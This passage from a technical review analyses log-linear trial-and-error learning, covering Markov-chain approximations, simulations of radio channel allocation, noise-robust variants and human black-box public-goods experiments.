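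The calculations add at most five transitional states to each pattern. In three of them, a player that was alone on its channel is hopeful, watchful or discontent. In the other two, a searching player has moved onto someone else's channel, and one of the pair is watchful or discontent. Ten players need at most 252 states. The main approximation is that only one content player experiments at a time, and only when everyone is content and getting what it expects. The one exception is the second experiment that turns a watchful player discontent, because an equilibrium would otherwise last forever.

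A chain of this size can be solved exactly on a computer. Let P be its matrix of transition probabilities, I the identity matrix and J a matrix of ones, and compute

M = (I − P + J)⁻¹.

The long-run share of time spent in state j, πⱼ, is the sum of column j of M, and the expected time to reach j from state i is (Mⱼⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)/πⱼ. Both quantities can therefore be calculated with one matrix inversion.

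In the two-channel game at ε = 0.02, the transition formulas imply that a collision lasts 25.3 periods and that a breakdown begins with probability 0.000792 in each settled equilibrium period. The exact figures are 25.5 and 0.000784. The small differences arise because the approximation treats two simultaneous experiments as if only one had occurred.

The six-state approach does much worse on this game. With one power level and two channels, it gives waits of 25 periods for the first player and 100 for the second, or 125 in total. But the second player doesn't have to wait, because it has a channel to itself as soon as the first one leaves. The error is smaller in the power-control game, because a player left alone usually still has to find its best power level. Gaveau and colleagues likewise report that the 2014 formulas give entry times far from their own except at high experimentation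 rates, and their own times agree well with simulations.

Gaveau and colleagues are right that their game does not need interdependence, but their reason, that every state of the chain can be reached from every other, is incomplete. That property ensures only that the long-run shares of time do not depend on the starting point. The players could still spend most of their time in collisions. They do not, because whenever two players collide, some channel is empty, so one experiment can end the collision, whereas it takes two to break up an equilibrium.

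### Comparison with the Marden–Young–Pao rule

Gaveau and colleagues applied the same method to the rule of Marden, Young and Pao, which has only the content and discontent moods and is designed to reach the highest total payoff. In the collision game the two rules have the same target, because the total payoff is highest exactly when everyone has a separate channel. To make the comparison fair, Gaveau and colleagues gave content players the same probability of experimenting under both rules, either 0.001 or 0.0001 per period.

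| | Log-linear trial and error learning | Marden–Young–Pao rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach equilibrium as n grows | Polynomial growth | Exponential growth |
| Share of time at equilibrium as n grows | Loss grows polynomially | Share shrinks exponentially |
| Faster with few players | No, but only slightly slower | Yes |
| Faster with many players | Yes | No |

These growth rates were read from computed curves rather than proved. The share of time spent at equilibrium was higher under log-linear trial and error learning for every number of players, including with five spare channels.

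Much of the gap arises because the Marden–Young–Pao rule has no waiting period. With five players on five channels, each experimenting with probability 0.001 per period, every experiment at equilibrium lands on an occupied channel. Under the Marden–Young–Pao rule, either at least one of the two players then becomes discontent or both accept the collision, so the equilibrium lasts about 200 periods on average. Under log-linear trial and error learning, the disturbed player waits and becomes discontent only if someone lands on its channel again in the next period. By Gaveau and colleagues' transition formulas, that happens about once in 200,000 periods.

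Discontent also spreads faster without the wait, because a searching player can unsettle someone new in every period. If all n players end up choosing among n channels at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is n!/nⁿ, which is 3.8% for five players and 0.04% for ten. This is a likely source of the exponential growth. With only a few players, simultaneous search helps, because they quickly find a good arrangement by luck.

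Gaveau and colleagues recommend the Marden–Young–Pao rule only for small groups in which steadiness is unimportant. That advice suits the collision game, where the best profile is an equilibrium, so a rule designed to find something better than equilibrium offers no advantage.

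## Simulations, and changes to the rule for noise and lasting agreement

The six-state formulas for the one-bit power-control game simplify both the learning rule and the radio channels. Rose and colleagues tested the formulas by simulating the full rule at ε = 0.02, with three radios on four channels and four radios on five channels. Each radio had between 6 and 10 power levels.

### Simulated radios

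Rose and colleagues estimated the share of time at equilibrium from runs of ten million periods. By the corrected formulas, four radios with eight power levels leave an equilibrium and return to one about every 3,500 periods, so a run contains about 2,900 breakdowns, enough to measure the share to within about one percentage point. At an experimentation rate of ε = 0.001, the same run would contain only about 11 breakdowns, and the estimate of time spent away from equilibrium could easily be off by a third. Simulation is therefore least informative at the low experimentation rates that Young's theorem covers.

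The simulations used two channel models. In the simple one, which the formulas assume, all channels are alike. In the other, called Rayleigh fading, the channel gains are random, as they are when a signal arrives by many reflected paths and no direct one. Rose and colleagues found the formulas "sufficiently precise" under both. The Rayleigh result is more informative because real channels differ from one another. However, the model keeps the gains fixed for the whole transmission, so the Rayleigh simulations tested the formulas on a less regular game but not on one with noisy payoffs.

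They also ran 1,000 simulations of 6,000 periods each, with four radios, five simple channels and eight power levels. On average, all four radios got through after about 600 periods and reached the equilibrium with the lowest total power after about 2,200. In between, the radios wasted only a little power. The formulas predict that the ratio of these two times equals the number of power levels high enough to get through on an empty channel. The simulated ratio of 3.7 would fit four of the eight levels being high enough.

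The time to reach equilibrium varies widely between runs. If the waits for the four radios have the relative lengths calculated earlier, its standard deviation is about 1,500 periods, and about one run in forty takes more than 6,000 periods.

Gaveau and colleagues tested a wider range of experimentation rates in their collision game, with three, five and seven players and either as many channels as players or two more. All players started on the same channel. They ran 5,000 trials to measure the time to reach equilibrium and a million to measure the share of time spent there. The formulas of Rose and colleagues matched the times to reach equilibrium only at high experimentation rates, so their success at ε = 0.02 is weak evidence that they work at lower rates. A corrected version of the formulas predicted the share of time at equilibrium well with three players on three channels, but overstated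 the time away from equilibrium with more players.

Gaveau and colleagues' own approximation was only slightly off at high experimentation rates, when players often experiment at the same time. It also somewhat overstated the time away from equilibrium, because it tracks only one discontent player at a time. Both errors shrank when there were two spare channels.

All of these simulations had at least as many channels as players, so they did not test the case in which a radio may fall silent and the others cannot make it discontent. The proof of equilibrium selection fails in that case. The results for larger groups come from the approximate chain because direct simulation becomes too slow.

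### Two equilibria in a small game

Talebi simulated Young's original rule to see how the response function φ affects the choice between equilibria. In the Entry Deterrence game, player 1 decides whether to enter a market and player 2 decides whether to fight:

| | Accommodate | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stay out | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

The pure equilibria are Enter–Accommodate and Stay out–Fight. Talebi ran the game 200 times for 50,000 periods at ε = 0.01 with each of three response functions. In these functions, u is the new payoff and ū is the old benchmark payoff. The players divided their time at equilibrium as follows.

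| Probability of accepting u, clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99 | Enter–Accommodate | Stay out–Fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001u − 0.05ū + 0.95 | 47.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.6u − 0.1ū + 0.05 | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.2u − 0.4ū + 0.15 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Talebi multiplies each share by 1 − ε, so the printed shares add up to exactly 99% for every function. This total cannot be the measured frequency of equilibrium, because exactly one player is experimenting in about 2% of periods. The shares show which equilibrium the players favoured, but not how often they were at one.

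The acceptance probabilities help explain the results. Suppose player 1 has lost a payoff of 2 and is searching. Under the first function, it accepts a payoff of 1 or 2 with nearly the same probability, about 0.85. Under the second, it accepts a payoff of 2 with probability 0.99 and a payoff of 1 with probability 0.45, which favours Enter–Accommodate. Under the third, if player 2 has lost a payoff of 2, it accepts a payoff of 4 with probability 0.15 and a payoff of 2 with probability 0.01, which favours Stay out–Fight.

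The second function responds most strongly to the new payoff, yet it favoured the equilibrium with the lower total payoff, 4 instead of 5. Pradelski and Young's theorem does not cover this game, which is not interdependent because player 2 cannot affect player 1 when player 1 stays out. Talebi found a similar dependence on φ in other two-player games and concluded that a designer can steer the players towards a chosen equilibrium, but knew of no general method for choosing φ.

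### Stopping at the highest payoff

In all these simulations, the players kept experimenting after they had found an equilibrium. Taupin and colleagues' *Improved* version of log-linear trial and error learning assumes that players know their highest possible payoff, which is scaled to 1. A content player with a benchmark payoff of 1 then never experiments, but it can still become watchful and then discontent if its payoff falls for two periods in a row.

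In the two-channel game at ε = 0.02, players who start on the same channel still wait about 25.5 periods for one of them to experiment alone. If players always adopt an improvement, the one who moved then stops experimenting, and the other stops one period later. They never collide again, whereas under the original rule they would keep colliding in nearly 4% of periods.

An *optimal* profile is one that gives every player a payoff of 1. Under their looser bounds on the acceptance exponents F and G, Taupin and colleagues prove the following for interdependent games:

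- If the game has an optimal profile, the players reach one with probability one and stay there.
- If it has no optimal profile but has a pure Nash equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are the equilibrium states with the lowest sum F(u₁) + … + F(uₙ).
- If it has neither, the stochastically stable states maximise min G − [F(u₁) + … + F(uₙ)], where the minimum is over all improvements that a player could make alone.

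The first part holds at any positive ε, not just in the limit. As long as some player gets less than 1, it can experiment repeatedly until it makes another player discontent. Discontent can then spread as in Young's proof, and the search can end at an optimal profile. This sequence may be very unlikely, but it has positive probability from every state, so it eventually happens. The theorem gives no bound on how long it takes.

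A discontent player must sometimes refuse even a payoff of 1, so Taupin and colleagues cap the probability of acceptance at a constant c just below 1. In the three-by-three game of Yongacoglu and colleagues, for instance, players who start outside the satisfaction equilibrium can reach it only because a discontent player sometimes refuses a payoff of 1. If c = 0.99, a discontent player refuses only one in a hundred of these payoffs, so reaching the equilibrium may take a long time.

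Taupin and colleagues change the Marden–Young–Pao rule in the same way, and the new version also settles permanently at an optimal profile if one exists. In 2024, they had published an application of the Improved version to channel assignment in clustered wireless networks.

### Why permanent agreement is possible here

The Improved version does not contradict Babichenko's theorem about permanent settling, because its players know the highest possible payoff in advance and settle only if all of them can get it.

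In the two-player game used earlier to explain Babichenko's result, both players get 3 at A–A, and the equilibria A–B and B–A give one player 4 and the other 2. Players who know that the maximum is 4 do not stop at A–A, because each thinks a higher payoff may be possible. They do not settle at an equilibrium either, because the player who gets 2 keeps experimenting.

A designer who is unsure of the maximum should guess high rather than low. If the players wrongly believed it was 3, both would stop experimenting at A–A, which is not an equilibrium. If they believed it was 5, they would never stop experimenting, and the rule would work much as it did before the change.

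If numerical payoffs are drawn at random, there is almost never a profile that gives every player exactly the maximum. In one-bit games, by contrast, success is the best possible result, every player knows this, and every satisfaction equilibrium is an optimal profile.

The power-control game lacks this advantage because its payoff also rewards saving power. A radio could get a payoff of 1 only by succeeding at zero power, which is impossible. So even a radio using the lowest power that works would keep experimenting, unless the designer gave it a lower maximum payoff that it could reach.

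### Experimenting less and less often

When there is no optimal profile, players can lower their experimentation rate over time instead. Let εₖ be the rate in period k. Taupin and colleagues apply a theorem about *simulated annealing*, a search method that makes random moves rarer as it proceeds. If the rate never rises, the probability that the process is in a state with the lowest stochastic potential tends to one if and only if

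ε₁^Γ + ε₂^Γ + ε₃^Γ + … = ∞.

Here Γ is the resistance of escaping from the deepest trap, the group of inferior states that is hardest to leave. If ε is fixed instead, the probability of being in an inferior state does not go to zero.

Under the original rule in the two-channel game, the only traps are the collisions. Leaving one takes a single experiment, so Γ = 1. The rate εₖ = 1/k falls slowly enough for the theorem, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. If the rate instead starts at 0.02 and falls by 1% each period, each player makes only about two experiments in total on average, and players who start on the same channel collide forever with probability of about e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. Taupin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that an exponentially falling rate may work better in practice, because the rates allowed by the theorem fall so slowly.

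This result is also compatible with Babichenko's theorem. When εₖ = 1/k, the expected number of experiments is infinite, so players escape from any collision. They also never stop experimenting, so actual play never settles, although departures from equilibrium become increasingly rare.

The rate must fall more slowly if the aim is to reach the best equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium. In Pradelski and Young's coordination game, B–B gives each player 50 and A–A gives each 40. Leaving A–A takes two experiments, so Γ = 2 and the rate can fall no faster than about 1/√k, which means it takes about a million periods to reach 0.001.

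With the best schedule for a known number of periods N, the probability of ending in an inferior state is of order N^−α, where α is the smallest ratio, over all traps, of excess stochastic potential to escape resistance. For a collision in the two-channel game, the ratio is 1/1, so ten times as many periods cut the probability to about a tenth. For A–A in the coordination game, the ratio is 0.02/2 = 0.01, so halving the probability takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many periods.

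All players must also lower their rates together. Talebi conjectures that a version of regret testing whose settings change on a schedule would similarly fail if the players were not synchronized.

### When payoffs vary by chance

So far, the same action profile has always given the same payoffs. Suppose instead that in the two-channel game a transmission fails with probability p = 0.01 even when the player is alone on its channel. The player cannot tell this failure from a collision caused by the other player's experiment. Under the original rule, one failure makes it watchful and two in a row make it discontent, so the probability per period that one of the players becomes discontent rises from about 2ε² to about 2(p + ε)².

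Chance does not end collisions, however, because they always fail. They last about 1/(2ε) periods, until somebody experiments. With the first of Talebi's response functions, about a quarter of breakdowns end in a collision, so the ratio of time in collisions to time at equilibrium is about

(1/4) × 2(p + ε)² × 1/(2ε) = (p + ε)²/(4ε).

The next table gives the resulting share of time that the players' benchmark actions are on the same channel.

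| ε | No chance failures | Chance failures with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.025% | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0025% | 20% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00025% | 71% |

With chance failures, the loss is smallest when ε equals p. As ε goes to zero, the loss approaches 100%, the opposite of what Young's theorem guarantees for exact payoffs. When ε is very small, noise upsets good outcomes much more often than experiments repair bad ones.

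*Trial and Error Learning for Dynamic Distributed Channel Allocation in Random Medium* proves that the original rule gives unsatisfactory results when radio channels vary at random. It proposes a *Robust* version with thresholds that keep small payoff changes from affecting a player's mood. This version restores the convergence guarantee if the random disturbance is bounded.

Suppose that payoffs never differ from their average by more than b. Two payoffs from the same action profile can then differ by up to 2b, so a threshold of 2b prevents false alarms. But a player is certain to notice a real loss only if its average payoff falls by more than 4b. The right threshold depends on the noise, and the Robust version includes a method for radios to estimate it during play. The paper also checks whether the disturbance is bounded under Rayleigh fading, and its simulations support the theory.

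Thresholds cannot help a player whose payoff is a single bit. A chance failure lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, exactly as a collision does, so a threshold cannot filter out one without the other. The player has to collect several bits before it reacts.

### Averages and bins

In the *Robust Improved* version of Taupin and colleagues, each player keeps the same action for a block of τ rounds and averages its payoffs. The player then sorts the average into one of the bins [0, δ), [δ, 2δ) and so on, with a separate top bin for an average of exactly 1. It treats a payoff as changed only if the new bin is at least two away from the benchmark bin. Otherwise, a player whose average payoff was close to the border between two bins would keep reacting to noise. The bins also keep the number of possible states finite, which the proof requires.

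The block length is τ = τ₀ ln(1/ε), rounded up, and the settings must satisfy

2τ₀δ² ≥ 1.

This condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random payoffs is likely to be from its mean. The probability that the average is at least δ above the mean is at most e^(−2τδ²), and the same bound applies below the mean. With the required block length, this bound is at most ε. A false alarm is then roughly as rare as an experiment, and a player still becomes discontent only after two false alarms in a row. Blocks must get longer as ε falls because otherwise false alarms would eventually outnumber experiments, as in the table above.

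| Bin width δ | Rounds per block at ε = 0.02 | Rounds per block at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 196 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 783 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 19,561 | 34,539 |

The four radios in the earlier calculation needed about 1,600 periods to reach equilibrium at ε = 0.02. If a round took a hundredth of a second, this would take 16 seconds with one round per period, but about 52 minutes with blocks of 196 rounds. Bins of width 0.1 would still be too coarse for the radios to find the best power level, because with β = 5 and eight evenly spaced levels, neighbouring levels differ in payoff by only about 0.024. Bins narrow enough to distinguish them would require blocks of nearly 14,000 rounds, and the search would take about two and a half days.

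The condition covers any noise that keeps payoffs between 0 and 1, so the blocks it requires can be far longer than necessary. In the two-channel game with 1% chance failures and δ = 0.25, it requires 32 rounds per block at ε = 0.02, but four are enough. A player that has recorded four successes in a block ignores a single failure in a later block, and two or more failures occur in only 0.06% of blocks. Taupin and colleagues point out that knowing more about the noise permits shorter blocks.

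Their theorem for noisy payoffs keeps the bounds on F and G but strengthens interdependence by requiring that any group that leaves out at least one player be able to change an outsider's average payoff by at least 3δ. If the game has a pure equilibrium, F is linear and ε is low enough, the players spend nearly all their time at two kinds of action profile. In the first kind, every player's average payoff is within δ of the maximum. In the second, no player can gain more than 3δ by switching alone, and the total payoff is at most 2nδ below that of the best equilibrium. Taupin and colleagues print this margin as 2δ, but their derivation gives 2nδ because each player contributes its own error. For four players and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.8, out of a maximum total of 4.

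For any given game, a small enough δ removes these margins and leaves only the best exact equilibria. Taupin and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks would then probably be too long to be practical.

Noise also weakens the guarantee of permanent agreement. An optimal state is permanent only if chance can never move any player's average two bins away from its benchmark. In the two-channel example with blocks of four rounds, two bad blocks in a row can still make a player discontent. If both players have a benchmark payoff of 1 and have stopped experimenting, this happens about once in 1.4 million blocks. Lowering ε over time has no proven benefit here, because the annealing theorem requires transition probabilities to follow powers of ε more closely than they do with noisy payoffs.

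## Laboratory experiments with people who do not know the game

The players in the proofs and simulations follow the trial-and-error rule by design. In *Learning in a black box* (2016), Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, including Young, tested whether people who see only their own payoffs search in a similar way. They took five search patterns from several payoff-based rules and looked for each one in the data, without fitting Young's rule or any other model to people's choices.

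### The black-box experiment

The stage game was a *voluntary contribution game*, also called a public-goods game, for groups of four. In each period, every player receives 40 coins and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by a rate of return e and divide it equally, so a player who contributes cᵢ coins earns

uᵢ = (e/4)(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) + 40 − cᵢ.

At the low rate, e = 1.6, a player gets back 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so contributing nothing is best whatever the others do. If everyone contributes nothing, each player earns 40 coins, although each would earn 64 if everyone contributed everything. At the high rate, e = 6.4, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, so contributing all 40 is best. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium at each rate.

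The experiment had 236 participants in 16 sessions. Each played four games of 20 periods, two at each rate, for a total of 18,880 decisions. A computer assigned participants to new groups at random every period. They played two of their games in the *black-box* treatment and two in one of the other treatments:

- In the black-box treatment, participants learned only that a "black box" would turn the coins they put in into some number of coins out, by a fixed formula with a random component. The instructions did not mention other players. After each period, participants saw only their own payoff.
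- In the *standard* treatment, they knew the rules and saw what their group members contributed.
- In the *enhanced* treatment, they also saw their group members' payoffs.

The main analysis covers the 124 people who played the black-box games first, because they had no earlier game to guess from. Their payoffs were noisy. At the low rate, a participant whose new group members together contributed 30 coins fewer than the previous ones lost 12 coins, the same amount they would have lost by contributing 20 more coins themselves.

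### How people searched

Nax and colleagues compared how people behaved after their payoff fell with how they behaved after it stayed the same or rose. All the differences in the table are statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Behaviour in the black box | Payoff steady or higher | Payoff lower | Related part of the trial-and-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% | Players search after a lasting loss |
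| Average size of a change | 9.2 coins | 11.4 coins | None |
| Standard deviation of changes | 13.6 coins | 15.6 coins | None |
| Went back after trying a new contribution | 8% | 21% | Players drop an experiment that fails |
| Average next change after an increase | −1.6 coins | −6.5 coins | None |
| Average next change after a decrease | +2.5 coins | +5.5 coins | None |

Only two of the patterns come from Young's rule: people searched more after losses, and they were more likely to undo a change that had lowered their payoff. Wider and more variable search after losses comes from a model of foraging bees, which look for nectar nearby until the supply drops and then fly far away. Under Young's rule, content players who experiment and discontent players both choose among the available actions with equal probability, so a loss does not make the moves larger. The rule also treats actions as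 an unordered list, so continuing in the same direction has no meaning under it.

People did not, on average, keep changing their contribution in the same direction after a good result. When an increase left them no worse off, those who changed their contribution again lowered it by 1.6 coins on average, compared with 6.5 coins when an increase was followed by a loss.

The test closest to Young's passive error concerns people who had kept the same contribution for two periods and whose payoff changed in the second because of what others did. The probability that they would search in the next period was 13% higher after a fall in payoff than after a rise (margin of error 4%). People thus reacted to losses they had not caused, even though they did not know that other players existed.

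The differences are in the direction the rule implies, but people searched far more often than players following the rule would. Even after a steady or higher payoff, they changed their contribution two times out of three. At an experimentation rate of ε = 0.02, a content player would experiment only 0.4 times on average in a 20-period game. When a change lowered their payoff, people returned to their old contribution only about a fifth of the time, whereas a content player always returns after a failed experiment. Some of these returns may be coincidences, because people favoured round numbers. *Learning in a Black Box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports that half of all black-box contributions were multiples of ten.

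People kept the same contribution more often in their second black-box game than in their first. This resembles a falling experimentation rate more than the fixed rate ε in Young's theorem.

Most of the patterns persisted when people knew the game. They changed their contributions less often, but were still more likely to change them after a loss. However, at the high rate in the standard treatment, people were not more likely to undo a change after a loss. The regression by Nax and colleagues also shows no significant effect of direction after a decrease in contributions, although they state that the effect held in the standard and enhanced treatments.

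### The parts of the rule without a test

The experiment did not test the rule's one-period wait before a search. People in the black box searched more after a single fall in payoff, which seems to conflict with this wait. But Nax and colleagues compared only adjacent periods, so some of these people may already have had several poor results. They also did not observe what payoff each person had come to expect. A direct test would lower some people's payoffs for one period and others' for two, then compare how often they search.

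The discontent mood also remains untested. Nax and colleagues measured individual changes. They did not test whether a person who starts searching keeps searching at random until some result is acceptable, or estimate how the probability of stopping depends on the payoff. Pradelski and Young use that dependence to favour better equilibria.

Players do not need discontent to reach equilibrium in this game. Each coin contributed changes the player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the others do, so improving moves always lead towards the equilibrium and can never form a cycle. The simple experimentation rule of Marden and colleagues would be enough to reach it. The game also has only one equilibrium at each rate, so it cannot be used to study which of several equilibria people would select.

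### How quickly people approached equilibrium

Nax and colleagues plot average contributions in each treatment but give no numerical rates of approach to equilibrium. At the low rate of return, contributions went from nearly random to low or zero in all treatments. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that average contributions in the original data began at 40–50% of the endowment and fell to about 15% by the final round, both in the black box and when people knew the rules and saw one another's contributions. In that round, most people contributed nothing, and about 4% still contributed everything.

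At the high rate, only some people learned to contribute everything. Play approached equilibrium more slowly than at the low rate, especially in the black box.

A measure from Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, helps explain this difference. If each coin contributed pays r coins to every member of a group of n, a player's *influence* is

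|1 − r| / (|1 − r| + r(n − 1)).

This is the share of the possible variation in a player's payoff that the player controls. With four players, it is 33% at the low rate (r = 0.4) but only 11% at the high rate (r = 1.6). A misplaced coin lowers the player's payoff by 0.6 in both cases, but at the high rate the other players' choices can hide this loss much more easily.

Burton-Chellew and West tested the effect of influence in a black-box experiment with 216 people, who had 20 coins per round and stayed in the same group for 16 rounds. Each person played three games, but only the first counted towards the results. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, at most five people mentioned anything social, and more than half wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing. In 2022, they repeated the games with computer partners that contributed at random, and extended two of them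 to 40 rounds. The equilibrium contribution is zero in every case.

| Group size | Return per coin | Influence | Final contribution with people, 16 rounds | With computers, 16 rounds | With computers, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 3.0 coins | 4.7 coins | Not run |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 10.1 coins | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 10.3 coins | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |

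With low influence, people seemed to have learned nothing after 16 rounds, but after 40 they contributed significantly less, so a short session can hide slow learning. Even 40 rounds are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of periods that simulated radios need, and too few to measure the long-run shares of time in Young's theorem.

The results with human and computer partners did not differ significantly. This helps experimenters who want to control what partners do, but it also means these games show little about the *interactive* part of interactive trial and error learning. A player's best contribution never depends on what the other players do, so their learning adds noise to the player's payoffs without changing what the player has to learn.

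### Why contributions fall when people know the game

In ordinary public-goods games, people know the rules and contributions still fall. One explanation is that many people are confused at first about which choices earn the most and learn from their payoffs, as they must in the black box. The other is that most people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if others do and cut back when others contribute less than they had hoped.

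Burton-Chellew and West's 2021 paper compares the two explanations using 17,940 participants in 237 published games where contributing nothing is the most profitable choice. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in smaller groups and when the return per coin was lower, as expected if people were learning from their payoffs. Group size and return mattered less when people could also see their group members' payoffs, which always show that those who contribute less earn more.

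The paper also covers ten games in which contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, so selfish and altruistic players who understood the game would both have contributed everything. Contributions began at 66% and then rose faster where players had more influence. This is hard to explain with a theory based only on disappointed cooperators.

Comparing games is not enough to distinguish learning from conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators might be more patient when contributions do more good, which would also make contributions fall more slowly in larger groups or at higher returns. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and all fitted the data less well than learning did. But they assumed that the mix of cooperative and selfish people does not depend on group size or return. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote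 cooperation* gives this assumption some indirect support, since it finds no significant change in one-time contributions when the return doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) give stronger evidence because they randomly assigned the feedback each group saw. They explained the game to 616 people and put them in fixed groups of four for nine rounds.

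| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 percentage point |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 points |

Showing participants their own payoff made contributions fall about 1.5 points faster per round. It should have changed nothing, because people who know the rules and see the others' contributions can calculate their payoff themselves. Before the game, 82% of participants also contributed when their partners were computers, which cannot benefit from kindness. Only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others contribute. When asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

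Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, but their data are also consistent with a larger one. Compared with no feedback, the estimated effect is a further fall of 0.9 points per round. The 95% confidence interval extends to 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.7-point difference between seeing one's own payoff and seeing others' contributions. The experiment shows that payoffs matter even to people who have read the rules, but it does not rule out a substantial social response.

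The best evidence for social motives comes from people who were told how the game works. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher told some participants which choice would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. These participants contributed an average of 7.5 out of 20 coins over ten periods, compared with 9.1 for those with ordinary instructions, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 93 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but confusion about which choice paid best can hardly explain why the informed group contributed so much.

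*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* follows loan groups through several cycles. Their financial contribution rates fell by an average of 0.64% per round within a cycle but rose by 4.2% at a restart, even in groups that stayed together. Someone who has simply learned that contributing is costly should not forget this when a new cycle starts, whereas a conditional cooperator might give the others another chance. However, these groups had real loans and continuing relationships, so their motives may differ from those of anonymous laboratory participants.

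The two sides also disagree about how to measure confusion. Wang and colleagues made participants pass a quiz before playing and then found that at most 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) dispute this study in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. In one of the study's two experiments, 74% still gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Wang and colleagues consider this question irrelevant to understanding the game, but Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should answer it correctly. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they cannot show that the quiz removed the confusion.

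The two explanations can both be partly right. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, compared an ordinary game with one in which they withheld the information players needed to understand the game. Learning under confusion accounted for 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game, a figure they regard as a lower bound. The preference for conditional cooperation may also weaken as people play, and Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite *The stability of conditional cooperation* as evidence of this.

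The dispute matters less for the trial-and-error rule than for theories of human kindness. People in the black box do not know what others contribute and cannot respond to it, so the fall in contributions there must come from payoffs. Whether the same process causes the fall in ordinary games is a separate question, and Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that similar average contributions do not prove that it does.

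### Other games and one-bit feedback

People may soon change their learning rule, whereas a player under the trial-and-error rule changes only its mood and benchmarks. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) studied a competitive game and found that participants began with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better-adapted ones. Participants who could see information about their own payoffs were less likely to switch to rules that favoured cooperation, and they cooperated less in the long run.

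The black-box participants saw numerical payoffs, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how people would respond to one-bit feedback. People who see numbers can notice that a bad result is slightly better than the last one, but with one-bit feedback, someone who keeps failing sees the same signal every period.

The trial-and-error rule and the rule of Perlaza and colleagues respond quite similarly to a new loss, but they differ when players in the two-channel game are used to colliding. These players rarely experiment under the trial-and-error rule, but they separate within a few periods under the other rule. An experiment in which pairs of people start on the same channel and see only success or failure could distinguish the two rules within a few dozen rounds.
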